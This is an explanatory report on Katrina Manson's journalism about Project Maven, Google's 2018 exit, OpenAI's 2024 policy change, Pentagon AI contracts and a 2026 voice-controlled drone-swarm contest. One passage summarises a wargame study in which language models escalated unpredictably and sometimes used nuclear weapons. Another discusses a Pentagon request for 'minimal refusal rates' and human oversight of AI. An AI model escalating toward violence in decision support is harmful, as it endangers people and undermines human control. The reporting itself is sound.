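# Katrina Manson's reporting on OpenAI and other frontier AI companies turning to military work

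## Katrina Manson, Project Maven and Google's withdrawal, 2017 to 2023

Katrina Manson reports on technology and national security for Bloomberg News. Much of her work covers the US military's use of artificial intelligence and, increasingly, the role of the frontier AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI), which build the most capable general-purpose models. Her book *Project Maven* (2026) is a history of the programme through which the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War) brought AI into intelligence work and then into targeting. Google took part in the programme, but its staff revolted in 2018 and it let its contract lapse. By 2026 Google had returned to military work, and its main rivals were doing such work too.

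### Manson's career and method

Manson began writing about the future of war in 2017, when she became US foreign policy and defence correspondent for the Financial Times. She moved to Bloomberg in 2022. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026), an excerpt from her book, traces her interest further back, to a dozen years of reporting from African countries and a flight out of Afghanistan in 2009 beside British soldiers who had just lost friends in combat.

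Manson set out to learn what AI does on the battlefield. Campaigners wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, and officers argued that AI would deter wars and save lives, but she told The Wire China that neither side had public examples of how an algorithm performed in combat or what a soldier did with one. She chose this subject over others in AI because the question of whether AI will have a role in taking life seemed to her "very crucial and immediate", more so than the long-term, existential risks that occupy other people. She bases this priority on urgency and does not argue that the distant risks are small.

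Manson's book draws on more than 200 interviews with insiders and opponents, according to her publisher's page, W. W. Norton's *Project Maven* (2026). Her central source is Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven from 2017 until late 2021. Manson spent almost a year trying to persuade him to talk. She told Hendrix (2026), in the podcast interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that they met in mid-2024 and then spoke every Friday for a year. He explained his aims but gave her no operational details.

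Manson relies heavily on interviews because documents are scarce. In his review, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) points out that the programme's budget is classified and that the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. He says military sources may sometimes have given her a curated view, but he also credits her with setting conflicting accounts side by side.

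### Computer vision over drone video

By the mid-2010s, American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes a case in which five people stared at a screen all day and still missed a good deal. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, was more worried about China, whose military had spent a decade studying American weak points. He wanted AI as a step towards autonomous systems that would keep the United States ahead.

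Cukor proposed to start with computer vision, software that picks out and labels objects in an image. According to Kraus, a colleague of his paid a San Francisco start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage, and the resulting demonstration put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The demonstration convinced Work. In his memo of 26 April 2017, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he told the team to organise the labelling of data and obtain algorithms, find the computing power to run them, and fit the results into existing military programmes in 90-day sprints. The first algorithms would detect and classify objects in drone video and alert analysts to them, in support of the campaign against the Islamic State.

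The memo does not mention targeting. In the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, Cukor spoke of 38 classes of object and of analysts doing two or three times as much work, and said AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". Manson found that targeting had been the intention from the start, although for several years the word did not appear even in internal discussions. Her evidence includes what the founders told her long afterwards, when the project had succeeded and they had less reason to be guarded about it.

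The first deployment, in Somalia at the end of 2017, went badly. The software judged each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and it flagged nearly everything. The operators disconnected it. A Maven specialist then worked alongside them to tune it, and during a live raid an algorithm spotted a person hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had seen. Still, according to Kraus's account of the book, more than half of Maven's detections at that stage were wrong. During the project's first year, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had described "frankly incredible success" and strong praise from military users. Manson had the advantage of writing later and interviewing people who had switched the software off.

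### What Google's staff objected to

Cukor wanted to work with Google more than any other company. DeepMind, its London-based AI laboratory, didn't reply to him, and he got no further with its Google Brain research group. Google Cloud, which was looking for customers, agreed to supply algorithms for the drone video. Cukor hoped it would also build a "Google Earth for war", a display on which an operator could click an object that AI had found and get its coordinates.

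Google signed its Project Maven contract in September 2017 through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor. The Intercept (2018) described this arrangement as an attempt at concealment. Google executives played the work down as a $9 million deal, while the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

In the spring of 2018, a protest letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gathered more than 3,100 employee signatures, according to a New York Times report excerpted by CNAS, a Washington think tank. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reproduces the letter, which opens with the principle that Google "should not be in the business of war." The signers demanded that Google cancel Project Maven, and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology.

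Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories' main argument was that this ruled out only a narrow set of direct uses, and that the military could easily use the technology for those tasks once it had it. They objected to helping with surveillance that might have lethal results, even if someone else fired the weapons. They also feared for Google's reputation and its ability to recruit, and they dismissed the point that Microsoft and Amazon were doing similar work. Google responded publicly that its technology was for "non-offensive uses only".

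The staff were right about where Maven was heading. Manson told Hendrix that the campaigners' fears were well founded, and her account of the founders' intentions supports this. Greene's assurance did not describe the programme, though it may have described the contract accurately.

The demand was also so broad that a company accepting it would have stayed out of warfare altogether, however many people stood between its software and a weapon. The red lines that AI companies have drawn since (uses they refuse to permit whatever the customer offers) allow far more military work. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) uses the 2018 revolt as a benchmark for how much leverage Google's workers had since lost.

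Several employees resigned. On 1 June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would let the contract run out in March 2019, as Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported. Manson prefers to say that Google did not renew the contract, which is more precise than "withdrawal". Google's algorithms went on supporting operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended.

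The staff did not get the policy they had asked for either. Google's AI principles of June 2018 ruled out AI weapons but allowed other military work. Casilli (2018), one of the academics who had signed a letter supporting the employees, noted this at the time in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its*. The next year The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, repeated the pledge not to renew the contract but appeared to hedge on cutting every tie with Maven. Manson later learned that a small company, Xnor.ai, had maintained the algorithms for the Pentagon after the contract ended, until Apple bought the company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

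### Palantir and the Maven Smart System

Google was leaving, and Cukor still had no display. He rang Aki Jain, an early engineer at the data-analysis company Palantir, and flew out to make his pitch. Palantir was reluctant at first because it wanted to analyse data and had little interest in building an attractive display for other people's analysis. It then agreed, and spent about six months developing a prototype in competition with other organisations, some of which dropped out.

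Cukor had known Palantir since 2009 and had helped bring its software to US forces in Afghanistan in 2011. Manson concludes that he always expected the company to win. Critics accused him of favouritism, which he denies, and Manson knows of no complaint against him that succeeded. It is also disputed how badly Palantir needed the work. Several of her sources said the company had been on its way out of the Pentagon.

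The prototype became the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes it from Project Maven, the programme it came out of, which includes many AI efforts. The Maven Smart System is a software platform, built by Palantir, that combines many streams of intelligence on a single map-based screen. In 2024, US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, used it to draw on 179 data sources.

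In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite or drone imagery with a yellow box. The user selects a target and sees which aircraft or other weapons are in the area, compared by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then picks a weapon, orders the strike and watches the result, all on the same platform. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an early trial at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in 2020. An AI program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

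The system had its first large test in the war in Ukraine. The algorithms had been trained on other terrain and could not recognise tanks in snow. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent until suppliers retrained the models on new satellite images. By May 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was regularly passing "points of interest" to Ukrainian forces, a phrase that avoided the legal implications of "target". The corps sent 267 of them on its busiest day.

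An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversaw part of Maven, told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit in a day from under a hundred to a thousand. This is one official's estimate of capacity, and it does not show how many of the targets would be the right ones. CSIS judges that the platform can speed up decisions without making analysis less rigorous. Manson is more cautious, and told Hendrix that the public could not know this without learning how long the military spends on each decision and how many sources it checks.

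### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Military leaders often promise that there will always be "a human in the loop", which usually means that a person decides before each attack. Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons calls only for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of force. Manson calls this wording vague and reads it as implying something closer to supervision.

Suppose a commander declares a stretch of sea a war zone and sends in drones to attack any enemy warship they find there. No human is in the loop, because nobody approves the individual strikes. But the commander chose the area, the type of target and the timing, and the Pentagon could hold that this was enough human judgment. The drones would still be fully autonomous weapons, in the sense that they select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack.

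Unlike weapons of that kind, the Maven Smart System leaves the final decision to strike to a person. It changes the human role more gradually. The team building it counted six points in the decision cycle where humans were present. In her reporting in 2023 and 2024, Manson found that computers were replacing people at three of those points and that the human was becoming a supervisor at one. An officer in her book, who was the human in the loop, describes approving the algorithm's findings in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

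### The trial of five language models, July 2023

The Pentagon was still using the looser phrase in June 2023, when its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (2023) announced a new round of its Global Information Dominance Experiments, exercises in sharing data across military commands. The office's head, Craig Martell, promised faster "human-in-the-loop decisions". Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer of the Air Force led the round, which ran from 5 June to 26 July. It became the setting for one of Manson's first stories on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, which are trained on vast amounts of text.

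Bloomberg published the story in early July, and *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of LLMs in military decisions, cites it under her name. The Pentagon was testing five LLMs, for the first time according to a summary by OODA Loop, a security news service. The military had given the models classified operational information so they could answer questions about real matters. One purpose of the tests was to see whether the models could help plan a response if tension with China escalated.

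In an early test, a model handled a request for information in ten minutes. The usual process often takes days and occupies several people. Strohmeyer called the test "highly successful" and thought the military could deploy such models "in the very near term", but he also said that the technology was not "ready for primetime right now". A Royal Australian Air Force digest of the story lists concerns about false information, unintended consequences and the models' own vulnerability. Strohmeyer's view had changed little by the ninth round of the experiments, when supply officers tried similar software on logistics plans. According to Breaking Defense, he said then that generative AI was neither a "panacea" nor a "Pandora's Box of evil".

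The Pentagon did not disclose which five models it was using. Scale AI, a data-labelling company that had grown through its work on Maven, said that its Donovan platform was one of them. The other four remained unnamed. OpenAI changed its rules on military use six months later, in January 2024.

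## OpenAI's policy change of January 2024 and the contracts that followed

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy forbade "activity that has high risk of physical harm", with examples that included "weapons development" and "military and warfare". That day, OpenAI published a rewritten policy without the phrase "military and warfare". The new policy barred customers from harming themselves or others, and its examples of harm included developing or using weapons, injuring people and destroying property. OpenAI did not announce the change, which The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) first reported two days later.

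The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still describes the January 2024 revision only as clearer wording with more guidance for particular services. Niko Felix, a spokesman, at first gave The Intercept much the same explanation, saying the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember. He declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. In a later email, he added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work and that the new policy gave it "the ability to have these discussions".

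The new rule was stricter in one respect, because it explicitly prohibited using weapons as well as developing them. But it no longer banned military work in general, so a customer in the armed forces had to ask only whether a particular job would cause harm. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems who had written a paper on safety risks with OpenAI researchers, thought the new rule put flexibility and legal compliance ahead of safety. She pointed out that much of what armies do is lawful, including developing weapons.

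### The Bloomberg story of 16 January 2024

Four days after the Intercept story, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, described two projects in an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024), she said OpenAI was developing cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon and had held initial talks with the US government about preventing suicide among veterans. She said the old policy had been "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", and that many people had thought it ruled out work that OpenAI considered desirable.

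The cybersecurity work was part of the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The competition aimed to produce software that automatically finds and repairs flaws in other programs, especially the open-source code that critical infrastructure relies on. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were also helping.

Stars and Stripes (2024) noted that OpenAI had announced its part in the contest in August 2023. The company had therefore been working with a Pentagon agency for about five months before it changed its rule against "military and warfare" to permit the work. When The Washington Times (2024) asked about this, OpenAI replied that it had not been clear whether the old policy allowed such projects.

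Manson's name is not on Bloomberg's story about the policy change. The syndicated copy credits only "Bloomberg News", and the updated version, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Ends Military Ban for Cybersecurity, Veteran Projects* (2024), has no byline. Her feature on AI warfare appeared in Bloomberg Businessweek the following month. Her reporting adds an explanation of why OpenAI and its rivals came round to military work.

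### Three jobs under the old and new wording

The old policy did not clearly allow or ban a tool that repairs software flaws. If "military" described the customer, the policy banned any work for DARPA. But the word appeared in a list of activities with a high risk of physical harm, and repairing software carries little such risk, so OpenAI could fairly call the rule unclear. The new wording allows the work because it forbids only unauthorised activity that breaches the security of a system.

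A ban on military use and warfare is even less likely to cover help for suicidal veterans, because veterans have left the armed forces and counselling is not warfare. Only a rule against having the Pentagon as a customer would have prevented this work. The new policy forbids promoting suicide but not preventing it, though in practice software had trouble telling the two apart. *Describing the Framework for AI Tool Assessment in Mental Health* recounts a test in which a fictional user told a chatbot called OCD Coach that they wanted to die that day. The chatbot warned that the message might violate usage policies, then suggested a crisis hotline without giving a number. When the testers followed the link to the policies, the closest match they found was OpenAI's rule against harming oneself or others.

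The deletion mattered for the third job, software that assesses incoming drones. The old policy ruled it out on any natural reading, since air defence is a military activity. Whether the new policy allows it depends on how much of the system counts as the weapon. A program that classifies an object on a radar screen does not itself injure anyone, but its purpose is to help someone decide whether to fire a gun or missile, which is certainly a weapon. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, foresaw this problem the week the policy changed, telling The Intercept that it would be "disingenuous" to support warfighting systems while claiming no part in weapons, because command and control are part of how a weapon works.

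OpenAI could have solved the problem it described with an exception for cybersecurity and health care. Instead, it deleted the whole phrase, which also allowed work that Makanju had not mentioned. Palazzolo immediately noted in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, a newsletter from The Information, that the military could now use OpenAI's models to interpret data or write code, and that the company could enter a lucrative market.

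Military planning was another such use, and the Pentagon had already tried it with five LLMs in the 2023 trial that Manson reported. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cited her story as a reason to study how such models behave. In its wargame, eight simulated nations, all run by the same model, chose over 14 turns from 27 actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested, three of them OpenAI's, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The researchers warned that the results depended on their prompts and did not show how a deployed system would act. The Pentagon trial also did not hand decisions to a model. Still, a planning aid could do a great deal of damage without being a weapon, and OpenAI's remaining ban was mainly about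 weapons.

### From cybersecurity to air defence

The Pentagon quickly took up the offer. On 31 January 2024 Maynard Holliday, a senior Pentagon research official, announced that the department was preparing a research agreement with OpenAI, although it was "not anywhere near finalised". Roaten (2024) reports in *Pentagon to ink CRADA with OpenAI* that Holliday said OpenAI had asked the department for use cases to try out. Three weeks after the policy change, the company was looking for military uses beyond the two it had named in Davos.

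OpenAI also looked for help selling to the government. Lazzaro (2024) reported in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* that by October 2024 the company had a partnership with Carahsoft, a contractor that lets agencies buy technology with less paperwork. OpenAI had also hired its new security chief from Palantir. Its GPT-4 model had already reached American defence and intelligence agencies through a partnership between Microsoft and Palantir that offered AI services for classified work.

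That month OpenAI (2024) published a statement on the same day as a White House memorandum on AI and national security. The company argued that democracies should lead in AI and that the technology could help them protect people and deter adversaries. Its examples of possible work were modest: scientific research, logistics, translation, and the study and reduction of civilian harm. Two internal teams, Product Policy and National Security, would review each proposal.

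In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a start-up that makes drones and military software. The companies said in a joint statement that they aimed to improve the systems that detect, assess and respond to hostile drones. OpenAI's models would bring together urgent information and reduce the workload of human operators. Fortune (2024) reported that Anduril and Palantir had for years built their businesses around defence, while the established internet companies and some young AI firms avoided military work because they wanted to recruit and keep left-leaning engineers.

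The Anduril partnership was close to the third test case, and OpenAI could defend it as protection for soldiers under attack. But it has a weakness as a precedent, because attackers also use the same kind of software. Semafor had made this point in January with the example of Ukraine, where programs that analyse large amounts of data alert Ukrainian gunners to nearby Russian targets and let them fire much sooner.

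OpenAI later abandoned the distinction between attack and defence. In its 2026 principles for national security partnerships, it argued that the same capability may count as either, depending on purpose and context. Under the principles, uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", though they call for closer scrutiny. People must exercise "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force, but they need not decide on each action a system takes and may instead set the type of target, the area and the duration in advance. This standard is close to the Pentagon's own, which requires appropriate levels of human judgment, and neither rules out all fully autonomous weapons.

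The published rules for ordinary customers nevertheless kept the ban on weapons. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force from 29 October 2025, prohibited the development, procurement or use of weapons, explicitly including conventional ones. It also barred national security and intelligence work "without our review and approval". In the version that took effect in November 2026, OpenAI added that it may grant chosen partners exceptions to certain restrictions, and gave national security as an example. It did not specify which restrictions, so the public policy does not show exactly what a military customer may do.

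In 2025, Google dropped two pledges it had made after the staff protest of 2018, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). It had promised not to build technology whose main purpose was to injure people, and had ruled out some kinds of surveillance. Fortune noted that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it reportedly promised never to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes.

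### The agreements of summer 2025

At the start of June 2025, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of federal partnerships, said she was working on four projects. The Washington Times (2025) listed their partners as the national laboratories, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the defence industry. Two weeks later the Pentagon announced an award to OpenAI of up to $200 million for prototypes in "both warfighting and enterprise domains". "Enterprise" here means running the department as an organisation. OpenAI's own examples tended towards enterprise uses. AFP's *OpenAI wins $200 mn contract with US military* (2025) mentions better administration of health care for service members.

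The headline figure was a ceiling, and the Pentagon committed just under $2 million at signing, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. A later entry on HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists the value as $1,999,999 and the end date as June 2027, extended by a year. OpenAI received more from a little-noticed $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Poulson called it the company's largest public payout from the federal government and pointed out that Paul Nakasone, an OpenAI board member, had once led the command.

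On 14 July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which AI carries out a series of steps towards a goal. The announcement (CDAO, 2025) also said that the Pentagon was embedding generative AI models, which it did not identify, in its existing data platforms, including the Maven Smart System. This connected two subjects of Manson's reporting, Maven and language models.

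Albon (2025) observed in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not specify the missions. Albon also noted that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had recently produced a series of racist and antisemitic comments after an update. DefenseScoop asked whether officials had checked that the four companies' models were safe for operational use before awarding the contracts, but did not get a full answer.

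### What the contract records contain

Much of what is public about the contract terms comes from a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted, and published its findings in September 2026. It discloses in its report that it sued OpenAI in 2024 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT.

The contracts cover much more than access to a product. All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The Pentagon could brief them on its operations and plans and give them data for testing models on military problems. In return, the companies would advise it on its AI strategy, brief it on their models' performance and on where the technology was heading, and join its staff in simulated crises known as tabletop exercises. The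 shared aim was to refine the models for work in fields such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future products. Khlaaf, by then chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, called this a conflict of interest and argued for independent assessment. The Pentagon reasoned that the laboratories know best what is coming next. Both points can be right, in which case it would make sense to take the companies' forecasts and have someone else check them.

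Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, was more critical. She argued that agreements to work on autonomous systems cast doubt on the red lines the companies later announced. The contract language only partly supports her, because autonomous systems also include unarmed ones, such as drones that carry supplies. The descriptions of products that the Pentagon added later might have settled the question, but they are redacted.

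The most disputed phrase in the papers is "minimal refusal rates", which Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found in an updated version of OpenAI's agreement. AI companies train their models to decline some requests, a safeguard that works even when nobody from the company is watching. If a model seldom refused, the main safeguards would be the contract and the customer's own discipline. A separate document shows that both sides approved an expanded version of the agreement, with the same number, on 6 February 2026.

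OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said that the Pentagon had proposed the clause in an earlier draft, that OpenAI had rejected it, and that the final agreement did not contain it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then told Biddle a few hours later, after he had contacted OpenAI, to disregard this. A Pentagon official suggested that "wires" might have crossed. The lawsuit had sought only final contracts, and none of the released papers is marked as a draft. By OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse, but it remains unproven whether the company agreed.

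### Why the companies changed their minds

Manson attributes the industry's shift to rivalry with China, the war in Ukraine, political pressure, the search for paying customers, and the growth of separate government units inside the companies. The evidence supports some of these reasons better than others.

Semafor also credited China and Ukraine with dispelling the qualms that many entrepreneurs had felt, and its technology editor wrote of "a kind of techno-patriotism in Silicon Valley". The companies make a similar case in public. Makanju said in Davos that democracies "need to be in the lead on this technology", and OpenAI has repeated the argument since. The argument is serious, but it supports almost any military contract with a democratic government, so it cannot explain why OpenAI began with software repair and reached air defence within a year.

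The companies say less about money. A person quoted in Fortune described how scruples fade once large sums are on offer: "Once you get in, you want to expand." OpenAI's approach to Carahsoft and its request for use cases fit that description. But the known payments from 2025 were small, so the prospect of much larger contracts is a better explanation than the income itself.

The contract database lists OpenAI's 2025 award under the name OpenAI Public Sector, and xAI launched a product line called Grok for Government just after the July announcement. Separate government units may ease the old recruiting problem, since a company can hire people who want military work and leave other staff out of it. It is less clear whether political pressure influenced OpenAI's policy change in January 2024. The Pentagon had been courting Silicon Valley for years, but Makanju and her colleagues presented the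 change as the company's own choice.

Critics attribute the sequence to a slippery slope. Lazzaro wrote in October 2024 that OpenAI was already seeking military uses it had forbidden a year earlier, and that models could support deadly operations without functioning as weapons. The Anduril partnership followed within two months and the warfighting contract within eight, so her prediction held up well. But a slippery slope also suggests that OpenAI went further than it had intended. The evidence for that is weaker, because OpenAI removed the general ban in a single edit and asked the Pentagon for more work within three weeks.

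Seng (2026), in *Palantir, OpenAI und Google*, focuses more on what happens once the contracts are in place. He argues that the Pentagon and its AI suppliers now depend on each other, and that this shifts power from the state to a handful of companies. The 2025 agreements offer some support for this, since under them the suppliers advise the Pentagon on how to adopt their own products. But the dependence also gives the Pentagon leverage over its suppliers, as the request for fewer refusals suggests.

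## The Pentagon's contest for voice-controlled drone swarms, 2026

On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million prize contest for software that would let one commander direct a fleet of drones by talking to it. All four frontier AI companies tried to take part, some with their own bids and OpenAI as a partner in other companies' bids. The organisers said little publicly about the entrants, and most of what the public knows about them comes from exclusives that Manson reported for Bloomberg between February and April.

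The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for dealing with Silicon Valley, ran the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), part of US Special Operations Command. DAWG had taken over from Replicator, a programme to buy thousands of small autonomous drones quickly. Replicator missed an important delivery goal in August 2025, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026).

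Besides buying drones, the Pentagon had to find a way to operate them with fewer people. Ukraine sent more than a million drones to its front-line units in a year, but its soldiers operate them one at a time, and American commanders cannot spare the people to do the same. Earlier American trials of group control had been simple. In one, about a dozen boats carried out basic manoeuvres, and in another, drones followed choreographed movements.

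The organisers wanted an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a layer of software between the commander and the vehicles. It had to accept speech, text or touch and work with any type of vehicle, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). Companies had until 25 January to apply. The work would proceed in "sprints". A company had to complete each one to enter the next, and none could join after the first had begun. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief and DIU's acting director, promised that successful companies would "move immediately into follow-on contracts".

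Bloomberg reported that the contest had five phases over six months. It would begin with software alone, then use the software to coordinate real drones in the air and at sea. Later phases called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* interprets these phrases as finding a target and then attacking it.

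### From a spoken order to a moving swarm

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* reproduces sample orders from the guidance for companies. One was to "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", a diagonal formation. Another was for the vehicles to hold position, save battery and wait for further orders "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo".

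Software has to recognise the commander's words before it can carry out the Line Bravo order. Breaking Defense wrote that this was probably the biggest challenge, because AI handled speech worse than written text. But soldiers in combat want their hands and eyes free, and most people talk faster than they type.

A language model can then turn the sentence into a structured instruction specifying which vehicles to use, what they should do, and under what limits. Planning software divides the instruction into a task for each drone, and onboard control software flies the drones. Sensors must detect when something crosses the line, and a person or a program must judge whether it is a threat. An order to attack also requires a person or a program to identify the target and decide to strike.

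Military drone swarms are harder to coordinate than drone light shows, which, as DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* explains, usually follow pre-programmed routes under central control. Drones in a military swarm have to share information and adapt when some are lost, often while an enemy jams their signals. The contest guidance therefore required software that could cope with unreliable connections and might eventually have to run without the cloud. The software also had to show operators realistically what they could still communicate with, "preventing false assumptions of control".

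### Four companies, four stories

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) made OpenAI's part public on 13 February. The Pentagon had selected two defence technology companies partnered with OpenAI. Two of the article's several anonymous sources said OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or deciding on targets.

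Bloomberg also reviewed one of the two submissions, led by Applied Intuition, a defence contractor that makes autonomous vehicles. The submission placed OpenAI's technology in "mission control", to help translate voice commands, according to ThePrint's *Anthropic made pitch in $100 million autonomous drone swarm contest* (2026), a reprint of a later Bloomberg story. This supports the anonymous accounts of OpenAI's role. An OpenAI spokesperson said that any support would stay within the company's usage policies. Its published policy prohibited developing weapons, which implies that OpenAI did not regard translating commands as weapons development.

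On 16 February, Manson reported in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* that Elon Musk's SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were also competing. Her sources, again anonymous, expected the two companies to work on the whole project, and no limit on their role is publicly known. xAI was also recruiting engineers with security clearances for work with the Pentagon.

SpaceX was an established defence contractor, but its business was rockets and satellites, not software for offensive weapons. Musk had signed a 2015 open letter warning of the dangers of autonomous weapons, and had argued against making "new tools for killing people". According to Reuters' *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*, SpaceX and xAI did not immediately respond to questions, and the news agency could not verify the story. It is therefore unclear whether Musk had changed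 his mind about such weapons or believed this system would leave people in control.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2 March 2026) revealed that Anthropic had entered a bid while negotiating with the Pentagon over the company's red lines, one of which was fully autonomous weapons. A person familiar with the bid said that Anthropic's Claude model would have translated a commander's intent into instructions and coordinated the fleet, but would not have chosen targets or made decisions about weapons. Anthropic thought this respected its red line because a human could monitor the swarm and stop it if necessary. It also proposed a joint research programme with the Pentagon on developing and evaluating autonomous weapons safely.

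By these accounts, Anthropic sought a larger technical role than OpenAI, whose part did not extend to operating the swarm. Anthropic had argued that AI was not yet reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, so it had a reason to help test them even while it was fighting the Pentagon over them.

The Pentagon did not select Anthropic's bid. Bloomberg could not immediately find out why, and the company declined to comment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's order against doing business with Anthropic probably does not explain the rejection, because he gave it on 27 February, about two weeks after the first reports of selected bids. But the negotiations over the red lines had already become difficult by then and may have counted against the company.

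Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) revealed Google's involvement on 28 April. The Pentagon had accepted Google's submission, but the company withdrew on 11 February, two days before the story about OpenAI. Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources and records it had reviewed. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing", according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, which reprints the story. The records showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

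A spokesperson for Google Public Sector told Bloomberg that "we decided not to pursue a bid", so that the company could concentrate on work better suited to its models. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that Google had already submitted a proposal and the Pentagon had accepted it. The spokesperson did not address questions about the ethics review. The review's timing suggests that ethical objections contributed to the withdrawal, but the published details do not include the reviewers' conclusions, so Google may have withdrawn because it lacked people or money.

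In 2018 Google announced, after a public staff revolt, that it would not renew its Maven contract. This time it left the contest before outsiders knew it had entered, and more than two months before hundreds of its researchers signed a letter against classified military work. According to records Bloomberg saw, several employees who had worked on the bid were disappointed and wanted to continue.

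| Company | Role sought | Stated limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI partner in two bids led by defence technology companies | Translation of commands only; no part in operating the swarm, weapons integration or targeting | The Pentagon selected both bids |
| SpaceX and xAI | Work across the whole project | None known | The Pentagon selected their bid |
| Anthropic | Translation of the commander's intent and coordination of the fleet | No autonomous targeting or weapons decisions; a human able to stop the system | The Pentagon did not select its bid |
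| Google | Not public | None known | The Pentagon selected its bid; Google withdrew on 11 February |

### Whether translating an order is weapons work

If a commander names a target and a program only translates the order, and does so correctly, the commander has chosen whom to attack. The program can also read the instruction back for a person to check before any drone moves, and a simpler program can reject instructions that break a fixed rule, such as a boundary the drones must not cross. Such checks are much harder when a model is steering many drones at once. The same translator could direct unarmed drones too.

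Some defence officials also wanted this limit. Several told Bloomberg that they worried about building generative AI into weapons platforms, and that it was important to have the AI only translate commands, not control the drones' behaviour. LLMs make mistakes and sometimes "hallucinate", or present invented information as fact. People familiar with the contest also told Bloomberg that humans had to stay firmly in the loop. The limit therefore had a technical rationale besides protecting OpenAI's reputation. But this caution conflicted with the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which aimed to spread AI agents widely across the battlefield.

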